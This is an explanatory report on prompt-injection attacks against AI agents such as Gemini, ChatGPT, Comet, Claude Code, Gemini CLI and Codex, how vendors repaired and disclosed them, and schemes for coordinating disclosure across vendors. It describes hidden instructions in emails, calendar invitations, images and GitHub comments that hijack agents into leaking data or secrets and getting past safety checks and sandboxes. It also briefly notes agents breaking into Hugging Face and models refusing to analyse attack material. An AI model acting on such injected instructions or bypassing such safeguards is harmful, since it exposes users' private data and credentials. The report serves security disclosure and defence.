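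The channel through which an attack leaks data can be hard to recognise. In January 2026 Miggo Security described an attack on Google's Gemini that began with a calendar invitation. When the user later asked about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could see under many companies' settings. The Hacker News reports that the flaw was fixed after Miggo reported it privately, but does not give the dates or the method. Restricting links, a natural repair for EchoLeak, would not have stopped this attack because the data never left the calendar.

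### When the repair leaves another way through

OpenAI twice in six months blocked the route attackers could use to take data out of ChatGPT. On 18 June 2025 the security company Radware reported ShadowLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature leak data from the user's Gmail inbox. OpenAI told Radware about the fix on 3 September, 77 days later. ThaiCERT's *ShadowLeak Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates the fix to early August, so Radware may have waited about a month to learn of it.

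The repair restricted how ChatGPT could build web addresses, which the attack had used to send data out. Before the end of September, Radware reported ZombieAgent, an attack that leaked data without breaking the new restriction. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* says the report went through the bounty platform Bugcrowd. The attack again entered through an email, or through a file that the user uploaded. It could also leave instructions in ChatGPT's memory and spread through the user's mailbox, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December.

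Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes the second repair. ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it directly. This rule is better than the first because it limits where the agent can go instead of banning one way of getting there. It doesn't obviously cover instructions stored in memory or mail that the agent forwards, although OpenAI may have handled those separately.

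Brave's retests of Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, are the most carefully dated. Brave found that a comment on a web page could hijack the agent when a user asked it to summarise the page. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account, using a one-time password that the agent read in the user's Gmail.

Chaikin and Sahib write in *Agentic Browser Security* that Brave reported the attack to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first repair on 27 July, which Brave found incomplete the next day. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice of publication. It tested again on 13 August, thought the attack was fixed, and published on 20 August with a demonstration. Further tests after publication showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped attacks of this kind, so Brave reported the problem again.

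Brave had therefore unknowingly published before the repair was complete. Its test on 13 August was evidence that the repair had improved, but a reworded attack might still have worked. Chaikin and Sahib recommended changes that depend less on how an attack is worded, such as asking the user before any sensitive action and keeping agent browsing separate from ordinary browsing. Brave competes with Perplexity and was building its own agent, so it had a motive to publicise the problem, but that doesn't make its test results less credible.

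Brave disclosed a second finding more quickly. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Brave found on 1 October that barely visible text in an image could hijack Comet when the user asked about a screenshot, and told Perplexity the next day that it would publish. On 21 October, after Brave had published, Willison wrote that he couldn't tell from its post whether the flaw had been repaired. Three weeks is a short wait before publication, though Perplexity had known since July that Comet followed instructions in web page text.

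### Novee's three rounds with Claude Code

In 2026 Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds AI agents that test companies' defences, showed how to hijack the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Gemini CLI (Google) and Codex (OpenAI). The attacks began with text that a stranger can post on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and that an agent reads automatically. An attacker could steal passwords and access keys, and use them to tamper with software that other people install. Meged attacked the vendors' own projects in their default settings, so the attacks did not depend on a customer's mistake.

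In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he says he thinks the hijacked model was only the delivery mechanism, and he blames the *harness*, the software that carries out the model's commands and decides which ones need approval. A harness may approve a command because the command only reads a file, and then post the output in public because it posts all output. This can publish a secret even though each decision looks harmless on its own.

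Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes three flaws that Meged found in Claude Code's automated workflow, each after Anthropic had repaired the previous one. The first attack got a harmful command past 23 safety checks, and Anthropic responded by removing the agent's access to the command line. Meged then stole secrets with read commands that the agent could run without approval, and finally leaked them through a website that the agent could visit without asking. He says he could tell from each patch where the boundary had moved, and so where to look next.

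Anthropic published an advisory for the last flaw on 13 June, according to Wiz. In the text, which GitLab reproduces, Anthropic thanks Novee and says that users with automatic updates already had the fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates the public CVE entry to 23 June. The Nixpkgs security tracker's *NIXPKGS-2026-1974* rates the severity 6.0, or medium. The score is moderate partly because the attack needs particular conditions and reveals data without altering anything.

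### Google changes the design and OpenAI changes its own project

Google gave the Gemini CLI flaw that Meged found the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an advisory dated 24 April. An attacker needs no account and no action by a victim, and can expose, alter or disable systems beyond Gemini CLI.

Google also made the most disruptive repair of the three. According to Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, when Gemini CLI ran unattended, it used to trust whatever project folder it was working in and load settings from it. Google changed this behavior and warned that customers' existing workflows might break. Companies don't usually inconvenience their customers to stop one attack, so Google had presumably decided that the design was at fault.

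In the Codex attack, an early stage of an automated workflow wrote malicious instructions into a file, and a later stage with more privileges read the file as trusted. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that OpenAI separated the stages in its own project and documented that the file is untrusted. But ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* says that Codex itself received no update, so other users have to change their workflows. More than 100 public projects had settings similar to those Novee attacked. Witts writes that all the vulnerabilities have been patched, but for Codex that seems to be true of OpenAI's project and not necessarily of others.

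### Whether paying for each bypass hides the fault

Anthropic paid Meged bounties across the rounds. He thinks paying was right and says the fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy. But he objects that a bounty covers one specific bug, so a vendor can pay it, close the report and consider the problem solved while the design that allowed the bug stays in place. He points out that Google called its change an update to the trust model, which at least identifies the design as the problem.

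The three rounds support Meged's view of the design. If Anthropic was already paying only once per underlying cause, it must have treated what he considered one cause as several. It is less clear that the payments did harm. Removing command-line access did much more than block a single attack, and Witts reports that Anthropic has since added security features to Claude Code. Without the bounties, Meged might have stopped after the first round.

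A vendor could keep paying for each bypass but leave the case open until someone has reviewed the cause the bypasses share. Help Net Security does not quote a reply from Anthropic on this point.

Meged proposes that the harness check again when it uses something, instead of relying on an earlier approval. In the invoice example, the software would approve reading a customer's record, then check separately before putting the record in an email. He found the same mistake at all three companies, so he doubts that one security team can solve it alone.

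### Repairs without a public notice

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, and two Johns Hopkins researchers used titles and comments on GitHub to hijack AI agents and obtain access keys. The attack, which Guan calls Comment and Control, targeted Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three companies paid Guan, but none issued a CVE number or an advisory.

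The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic received the finding in October 2025, raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, and paid $100 in November. GitHub first dismissed the report it received as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Google paid $1,337.

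The repairs were modest. Anthropic blocked one tool that the attack had used and updated the security advice in its documentation. Google added standing instructions to help Gemini resist the attack. GitHub classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. Guan told SecurityWeek that a reworked attack could still succeed against Anthropic's agent because the agent kept more tools than a security review needs. He also said that the Gemini agent had kept all of its tools. His claim about Anthropic's agent is a prediction, since he didn't attempt a full bypass after the repair, but Novee's repeated success against a related Anthropic workflow makes it more plausible.

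Guan published on 15 April 2026, about six months after his report to Anthropic. In *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), he says he knows some users are still on a vulnerable version. Security scanners look for CVE numbers, so they would not have alerted those users. Guan's post included the attack text, as the blog VibeCodeHQ notes, so users of old versions got their first warning on the same day that attackers could copy the attack. A vendor advisory a few weeks earlier would have warned users before then.

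Guan made a similar complaint about Claude Code's network sandbox, which is supposed to stop the agent from contacting sites its user hasn't allowed. From 20 October 2025 an attacker could bypass the sandbox, and a hijacked agent could have used the flaw to send out stolen data. Anthropic closed Guan's report as a duplicate. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the company says its own staff had already found the flaw, put the fix in public code on 27 March 2026, and shipped it on 31 March, three days before Guan reported it.

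If those dates are right, Anthropic had a good reason to call the report a duplicate. The dates don't resolve Guan's other complaint, that the company issued neither a CVE number nor a release note. The gap had existed for over five months, and users who relied on the sandbox had no reason to check whether anything had leaked. Anyone who understood the public code change could also have learned of the flaw four days before users received the fix.

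An earlier flaw in the same sandbox did get a CVE number, but for a software library that most Claude Code users have never heard of, Guan says. Severity doesn't explain which flaws Anthropic gives notice of either. Anthropic published an advisory for Novee's flaw, rated 6.0, but none for Guan's, rated 9.4. Microsoft, by contrast, gave EchoLeak a CVE number even though customers had nothing to install. Notifying customers can't speed up the repair of a hosted product, but it lets them know when to check their logs.

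### Reports that vendors declined

In February 2026 Mindgard reported one weakness to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all three declined to treat it as a security flaw. When a programmer first opens a project in Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI, the agent asks whether to trust the folder, then accepts later changes to the project's settings without asking again. Someone who can alter a shared project could therefore change its settings to make the agent run commands on the programmer's computer the next time it starts. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* says that Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, while Google marked the one it received as intended behaviour.

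Anthropic held that trusting a project means trusting what people later add to it, and that users should review changes as programmers normally do. OpenAI warned that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them. Mindgard answers that the trust question doesn't refer to future changes or contributors, and that a reviewer can easily miss one altered word in a settings file. It also argues that these files change so rarely that users would seldom see an extra approval request.

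The vendors have a reasonable point that anyone who can change the settings can usually change the program as well, and the programmer will probably run that sooner or later. But a programmer has a chance to read new code before running it, whereas the agent acts as soon as it starts. Other vendors have shown that the repair is practical. Cursor fixed a nearly identical flaw in 13 days in 2025 and gave it a CVE number, and Microsoft's VS Code asks for approval again when certain settings change. Mindgard proposes that agents store a hash of the approved settings and ask for approval again if the current settings no longer match it, and Codex already computes something similar.

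Mindgard published its findings while the behaviour remained. Waiting longer would have gained nothing, because none of the three companies planned a fix, and users can protect themselves by checking the settings after each update. Mindgard included sample attack settings, which a warning didn't strictly need, but only summarised nine other routes into Claude Code.

Google's April redesign came about two months after Mindgard's report and also concerned trust in folders. It doesn't settle Mindgard's complaint because it covers unattended runs, where nobody is present to answer a question. Google responded to XM Cyber much as it had to Mindgard. XM Cyber had found that users with few permissions could take over more powerful accounts in Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine, and Google said the service was "working as intended", according to The Hacker News.

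### Retraining as a repair

No vendor in the published accounts of these cases describes retraining the agent's own model in response to a report, though some may have done so without disclosing it. The clearest example of training as a repair comes from jailbreak testing. From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent, and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers on particular weaknesses.

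The two teams met about once a week, and the institute attacked each strengthened version again. OpenAI reported that the institute found the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end, developing an attack that worked across the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. The institute also had help that no criminal would get, including prototypes, internal policies and accounts that OpenAI had agreed not to ban. The improvement is good evidence about stopping jailbreaks but weaker evidence about making an agent harder to hijack.

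Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more prompt injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may just repeat the same attack. This concern is realistic, since the Gray Swan contest included families of nearly identical attacks. Training on known attacks can still help a separate detector, as it did in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*.

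### The cases compared

A dash in the table means the published accounts give no answer. "Held back" refers to what the finder or vendor kept private at publication or until a later date.

| Case | Reported | Repaired | Published | CVE or advisory | Reward | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Preamble) | 3 May 2022 | No full repair | Months later, after others found it | – | – | – |
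| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | January 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | 11 June 2025 | CVE-2025-32711 (9.3) | – | Everything, until the repair |
| ChatGPT, ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | September 2025 | – | – | Full technical account, until after a webinar |
| ChatGPT Agent (CAISI) | July 2025 | Within one business day | 12 September 2025 | – | – | Technical details |
| Comet, web page text | 25 July 2025 | Partly, in July and August 2025 | 20 August 2025 | – | – | Little |
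| Comet, text in images | By 2 October 2025 | Unclear | By 21 October 2025 | – | – | Little |
| ChatGPT, ZombieAgent | September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | January 2026 | – | – | Little |
| Gemini calendar (Miggo) | – | Before publication | January 2026 | – | – | – |
| Claude Code Security Review (Guan) | October 2025 | Partly, date unclear | 15 April 2026 | None | $100 | Little |
| Gemini CLI Action (Guan) | – | Partly, October to November 2025 | 15 April 2026 | None | $1,337 | Little |
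| GitHub Copilot Agent (Guan) | February 2026 | Unclear | 15 April 2026 | None | $500 | Little |
| Claude Code sandbox (Guan) | 3 April 2026 | 31 March 2026 | Later in 2026 | None | Closed as a duplicate | – |
| Changed project settings (Mindgard) | February 2026 | Declined | Later in 2026 | – | – | Details of nine further routes |
| Gemini CLI (Novee) | – | By 24 April 2026 | Advisory in April, finder's account in late July 2026 | CVE-2026-12537 (10.0) | – | Full attack, until August |
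| Claude Code (Novee) | – | By 13 June 2026, after three rounds | Advisory in June, finder's account in late July 2026 | CVE-2026-54316 (6.0) | Bounties, amounts not public | Full attack, until August |
| Codex (Novee) | – | In OpenAI's own project, by August 2026 | Late July 2026 | – | – | Full attack, until August |

In Novee's cases with Google and Anthropic, the vendors published their advisories first. Novee described the findings weeks or months later, and Meged presented the full attacks in August at Black Hat, a security conference. This order is a good model because it gave users who followed the advisories time to update before anyone explained the attacks in detail.

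The table probably makes disclosure look more successful than it usually is. Researchers tend to publish after a vendor has responded and acted, and many bounty rules forbid publication until the vendor agrees. A report that nobody answered, or that ended in a permanent confidentiality agreement, may never become public. Security companies also have a commercial reason to test famous products, whose makers can afford large security teams. A small firm that makes an accounts assistant could easily be slower than any company in the table, so the average repair time in these rows would be a poor estimate for vendors in general.

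The people who found the attacks did most of the known retesting. Brave retested Comet, Radware retested ChatGPT and Meged retested Claude Code, and each found another way to attack the product. In these accounts, the UK AI Security Institute is the only government body that repeatedly tested a vendor's repairs. The accounts mention no outside retest for EchoLeak, the Gemini calendar flaw or CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, so readers have to rely on statements that those repairs work. Repairs that held up are probably also missing from the record, because a researcher who retests one and finds nothing wrong has little to publish.

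## Attacks that affect several vendors at once

Coordinated disclosure is simplest when one researcher reports to one vendor. Suppose the same malicious invoice can hijack AI accounting assistants from three companies. This is plausible, since one family of nearly identical attacks in the Gray Swan contest worked in 21 of 41 scenarios. If the researcher tells only one company, the other companies' customers stay exposed, and a confidentiality agreement with the first company may stop the researcher from warning them. Telling all three makes a leak more likely. The first company to publish a fix may also show attackers how to hijack the other two assistants.

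### Three companies that repair at different speeds

The companies in this example are Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder runs its assistant on its own servers, where outsiders can't see changes, and has a repair ready 10 days after the report. Birch has a repair ready on day 30, but it publishes its assistant's code, so anyone will be able to read the repair. Cedar is a small firm that needs 100 days for a full repair, but by day 25 it could make its assistant ask for approval before sending email.

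| Plan | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell only Alder | Alder repairs its assistant on day 10 | Birch and Cedar don't hear of the attack |
| Tell all three and let each release its repair when ready | Birch's code change appears on day 30 | Attackers who understand the change have up to 70 days to use it against Cedar's customers |
| Tell all three and hold every repair until day 100 | All three release their repairs together | Alder's customers wait 90 days for a finished repair, and Birch's wait 70 |
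| Tell all three and plan around Cedar's approval step | Alder repairs quietly on day 10, Cedar adds the approval step on day 25, and Birch releases its code on day 30 | Cedar's model stays easy to hijack until day 100 |

The last plan is probably the best. Its publication date depends on how soon the slowest company can limit the damage, which may be long before it can repair the weakness. The researcher would describe the attack on day 30 and withhold the invoice text at least until Cedar finishes the repair. The plan fails if Cedar refuses to add the approval step, or if a hijacked assistant can do serious harm without sending email.

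The risk of a leak grows with the number of companies and the length of the wait. Suppose each informed company has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the report on any given day (an invented figure). If $n$ companies know about the attack for $T$ days, the chance of at least one leak is about

$$1-e^{-0.001nT}.$$

For three vendors, that chance of a leak is 26% over 100 days and 9% over 30 days. For twenty vendors over 30 days, it is 45%. A researcher whose attack works on twenty products therefore has good reason to send most vendors a description and a workaround, and to give the working attack text only to those who need it to test a fix.

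The researcher could also tell the fastest company last. If Birch heard on day 0, Cedar on day 5 and Alder on day 20, all three could still be ready by day 30, and the chance of a leak would fall from 9% to about 6%. That is a small gain for leaving Alder's customers unprotected for 20 more days, and the researcher would have to guess the repair times correctly.

### How coordinators manage several vendors

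Software companies have long faced this problem because many products share the same components. A neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact the affected companies, pass on the report and negotiate a publication date. CERT/CC does much of this work through an online platform called VINCE, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also uses to run its own disclosure programme. CISA's stated goal, in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, is for the agency, the vendors and the reporter to disclose at the same time.

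Simultaneous disclosure would protect Cedar from an early release by Birch if Birch agreed to wait. But it might not give Cedar 100 days, because CERT/CC's usual limit is 45. Cedar would probably still have to rely on its approval step.

Each company may be at a different stage, which makes a case hard to track. *Designing Vultron* (2022), by Allen Householder of CERT/CC, sets out a protocol for cases with several parties. Vultron is state-based, meaning that it describes a case by its current conditions and defines which events can change them. It tracks three things:

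- **The report.** Each participant receives it, decides whether it is valid, and then accepts, defers or closes it.
- **The embargo.** Participants can propose, accept, revise or end it.
- **The flaw.** The record shows whether each vendor knows about the flaw, has a fix and has got the fix to users. It also shows whether the public knows, whether an exploit is public and whether attacks have begun.

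On day 27 of the example, Alder's fix is in use, Birch's is unfinished, and Cedar has only its approval step. All three are under the same embargo. If a stranger posts the invoice online that day, the flaw becomes public for all of them and the embargo serves no purpose. A shared record would let the coordinator see beforehand whose customers would be unprotected.

Vultron suits weaknesses in models less well because it treats a fix as either ready or not ready. Cedar's approval step and a filter that cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 5% don't fit neatly into either category.

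CERT/CC first listed disclosure challenges for internet-connected devices, and later recognised that many of them also apply to AI systems. For example, a company using Cedar's assistant may not know whose model the assistant runs on, just as the owner of a smart lock may not know who made its chip.

Systems for recording flaws have sometimes handled AI cases inconsistently. Cattell and colleagues describe a weakness that the security firm Skylight Cyber found in Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. CERT/CC issued a public notice in 2019, but the flaw did not get a CVE number. Some agent flaws, including EchoLeak, now get CVE numbers.

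Lauren McIlvenny leads the AI security response team at the Software Engineering Institute, the part of Carnegie Mellon that runs CERT/CC. She told Carnegie Mellon University that many AI flaws have probably gone unreported. She also said that people who do report a flaw often tell one vendor without checking whether other companies' products have the same flaw.

### The proposals that led to FLARE-AI

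In 2024 Cattell and colleagues proposed a system called coordinated flaw disclosure. They defined a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope, so a report wouldn't have to describe a security vulnerability. Developers would state the intent and scope in an extended version of the *model card*, a standard document describing a model. The scope could expand to include common uses the developer hadn't foreseen. Automated checks would help verify reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

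Cattell and colleagues wanted statistical evidence because models are expected to make mistakes. A developer learns little from one spam email that gets past a filter, but an easy, repeatable way around the filter is worth reporting.

Organisers tried the idea at the DEF CON hacker conference that year. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received detailed model cards and prepared statistically valid reports, and an independent panel could decide disputes. The trial showed that the process can work at an organised event, but it provides little evidence about whether competing companies would accept a panel's rulings or agree on a publication date.

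*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) grew out of a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI. It proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better infrastructure for sharing findings. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting website released in July 2026, is meant to provide the standard report and some of the infrastructure. It can't make a company open a disclosure programme or act on the reports it receives.

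### What a FLARE-AI report contains

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI after comparing 12 reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. Researchers wanted a short form, while the organisations that receive reports wanted more detail. As a compromise, FLARE-AI's form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows users only those relevant to their case.

The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions:

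- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the third answer is yes, the website blocks the report and directs the user to the authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The first two answers determine whether the finding becomes a vulnerability report or, if somebody has already used the malicious invoice to steal data, a security incident report.

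The required fields identify the reporter and the AI system, classify and describe the flaw, and record its impact and the time. Several optional fields are useful for attacks that work only some of the time. The researcher can add steps for reproducing the attack, statistics on how often it succeeds, and a session ID so that the vendor can find the conversation in its logs. Other fields cover evidence, affected groups and publication plans.

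A reporter's publication plans matter especially when a flaw affects several vendors, because one early announcement can expose all of them. Of the 12 existing systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's included a question about whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to.

Developers also told Longpre and colleagues that a model's name is rarely enough. Claude, for instance, has several versions and modes, and people can use it through Anthropic's website or products such as Cursor. For a hijacked agent, the vendor would also need to know which tools it had and which actions it could take without approval.

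The table compares FLARE-AI with seven of the other systems. "Information covered" is the number of categories, such as severity or evidence, that each system explicitly collects.

| System | Flaws accepted from | Required fields | Total fields | Information covered | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes |
| Google AI bounty | Its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 | No |
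| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Its own systems | 4 | 7 | 11 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any vendor | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| CISA | Any vendor | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any vendor | 15 | 53 | 19 | No |
| OECD framework | Any vendor | 7 | 29 | 21 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any vendor | 6 | 17–30 | 22 | Yes |

FLARE-AI covers the most categories, but its designers chose those categories. It is more impressive that it covers them with only six required fields. Whether this helps vendors depends on how many people fill in the optional fields.

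### Where the reports go

FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download the file and send it privately, or have FLARE-AI send it to chosen recipients. These can include dozens of AI developers, security agencies, coordinators and flaw databases. If the report names a model, FLARE-AI adds its developer to the recipients. The design also lets developers receive full technical details while incident databases receive only public information.

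The routing is limited by what the reporter knows. If the researcher has tried the invoice only on Alder's assistant, the report will name Alder, and FLARE-AI doesn't test the attack on Birch's or Cedar's.

Companies that receive the same report may still repair the flaw on different schedules unless they agree on a date, and the first public repair could expose the others. The connection to CERT/CC is therefore probably the most useful part of FLARE-AI for transferable attacks. Reports sent there arrive in VINCE, where CERT/CC and McIlvenny's team review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Carnegie Mellon University quotes McIlvenny as saying that this will allow "cross-platform examination".

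Little evidence exists so far about how well FLARE-AI works in practice. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They noticed that some terms were ambiguous and some questions lacked an "unknown" option, and the designers fixed both problems. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the system increases reporting, speeds up sorting or improves coordination.

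Several organisations have committed to connecting with FLARE-AI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it. However, Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that small companies may struggle to connect their systems to it. They also consulted no Chinese AI developers, which is a significant gap because attacks in the Gray Swan contest also transferred to China's Qwen.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

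AI companies can also warn each other directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members. They discuss it as a way to share jailbreak data and mitigations, but don't say whether it covers hijacked agents. As of August 2026, they were asking for public information on how much members used it.

Such an agreement could work quickly, since a few large companies can exchange attack text without a public database. But a small firm like Cedar would hear nothing unless a member passed the warning on. The public also can't tell from the agreement alone whether members share their most embarrassing findings.

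### The federal clearinghouse

The US government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is larger but mainly addresses software vulnerabilities rather than attacks on AI systems. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 directs the Treasury to form a voluntary clearinghouse that coordinates scanning for software vulnerabilities, validates them and helps distribute patches. The Federal Register text doesn't mention prompt injection, and it mentions AI agents only as tools that people might use to break into computers.

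Gold Eagle discloses flaws through VINCE, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. On 28 October, CISA official Jay Gazlay said VINCE was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases and would use AI to help sort them, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*.

A bug in Birch's published code would fit Gold Eagle's purpose. It is less clear whether the clearinghouse would handle a tendency of three companies' models to follow instructions in an invoice, although a researcher could still report it to CERT/CC through VINCE. That report might get low priority because Gazlay urged agencies to concentrate on internet-facing systems and flaws that attackers have already exploited. An accounts assistant may look like an internal system even though any stranger can reach it by email.

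Gold Eagle also appears to lack the government's main specialists in agent hijacking. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), from the vulnerability disclosure project disclose.io, cites reporting that the initiative excluded CAISI.

Experts disagree about whether the clearinghouse is needed. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos says the private sector is already doing a great job. Katie Moussouris is more hopeful and sees real value in a body that validates findings, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. A transferable attack requires that last function. But Dan Lorenc expects most people to keep reporting to vendors first and to use the clearinghouse only when a case needs national coordination.

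The government has not named the participants in Gold Eagle, according to Cybersecurity Dive, though Anthropic has said it will take part. Companies may hesitate to join for legal reasons. Gold Eagle relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from some liability when they share cybersecurity information. That law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, so a company would need to check whether it is still in force before counting on its protection.

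### The proposed independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a separate organisation to handle jailbreaks. In August 2026 this was still a proposal. The organisation would accept reports all year and verify who sent them. It would notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time, then give the labs a limited period to fix the problem. Afterwards it would help the finder publish with credit and release statistics on how long each developer took to fix its models.

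The article is about jailbreaks, but notifying vendors simultaneously would be just as useful for attacks that hijack agents. The organisation would have to contact the companies that build products on the labs' models as well as the labs themselves. Otherwise, the maker of the underlying model might be warned while Cedar, which decides whether the assistant can send email without approval, was not.

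Checking the identities of people who report attacks would help keep out criminals who want to learn from the process, but it would also deter researchers who fear legal trouble. A clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports, as CERT/CC and FLARE-AI do, and check identities only before paying a reward or sharing attacks that others reported.

### Who would pay and who would grade

Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacks funding for enough analysts to run a programme of Gold Eagle's size. The White House (2026) said in its July launch announcement that the initiative uses existing federal resources. Without more money, a report on a transferable attack could wait weeks or months behind ordinary software bugs, and the researcher's publication date might pass before anyone contacted the other vendors.

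Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that participating labs fund the rewards. The labs can afford it and would benefit from the findings, but they could threaten to leave if they disliked their grades. Fixed contributions over several years would reduce that pressure. Government funding avoids this conflict of interest but is vulnerable to political changes. Foreign companies may also be reluctant to report unfixed weaknesses to a US agency.

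An independent grader would have less reason than a lab to play down a finding, but might not score findings consistently. *Policy Pulse* describes an audit of the US National Vulnerability Database in which independent evaluators gave consistent severity scores 12% of the time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a shared rubric and outside specialists, which should help.

The damage from a transferable attack depends on what each vendor lets its assistant do. A clearinghouse could grade how reliably the attack works on each model, and each vendor could then grade the harm to its own customers and publish its reasons.

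### Storing working attacks in one place

A clearinghouse that holds many unrepaired flaws is an obvious target. Moussouris warns that attackers could break into one database instead of hacking more than a thousand separate projects and companies. Stored attacks on AI models may be more valuable to a thief than ordinary software exploits, which lose much of their value once users install a patch. An attack text that works on many models may stay useful after several attempted repairs.

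Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. However, their technical appendix describes ways for recipients to retrieve reports and export them in bulk, which would require someone to store them. Recipients also keep their own copies. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, is one of FLARE-AI's partners. *Policy Pulse* describes the theft of credentials, not flaw reports, but the incident shows that sharing reports with many organisations creates many places to steal them from.

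A clearinghouse could keep only the description, the list of affected products and a hash of the attack text, while the finder and the affected vendors keep the text itself. It would still need to see some working attacks. Gazlay says he needs proof before telling anyone to act, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest hosting shared datasets so that labs can train classifiers. Storing attacks separately and setting a deletion date for each would limit what an intruder could take, but deletion would make later retests harder.

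Using AI to sort the reports creates further problems. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, it first tried commercial models, but they refused to analyse the attack material, so its staff used GLM 5.2, a downloadable model. A clearinghouse's models could also refuse to analyse legitimate reports. A report about prompt injection may also contain text that hijacks the AI system reading it, and an attacker could submit a false report to do this. The sorting system should have no access to other reports and no ability to send messages, so that an attacker who hijacks it can do little.
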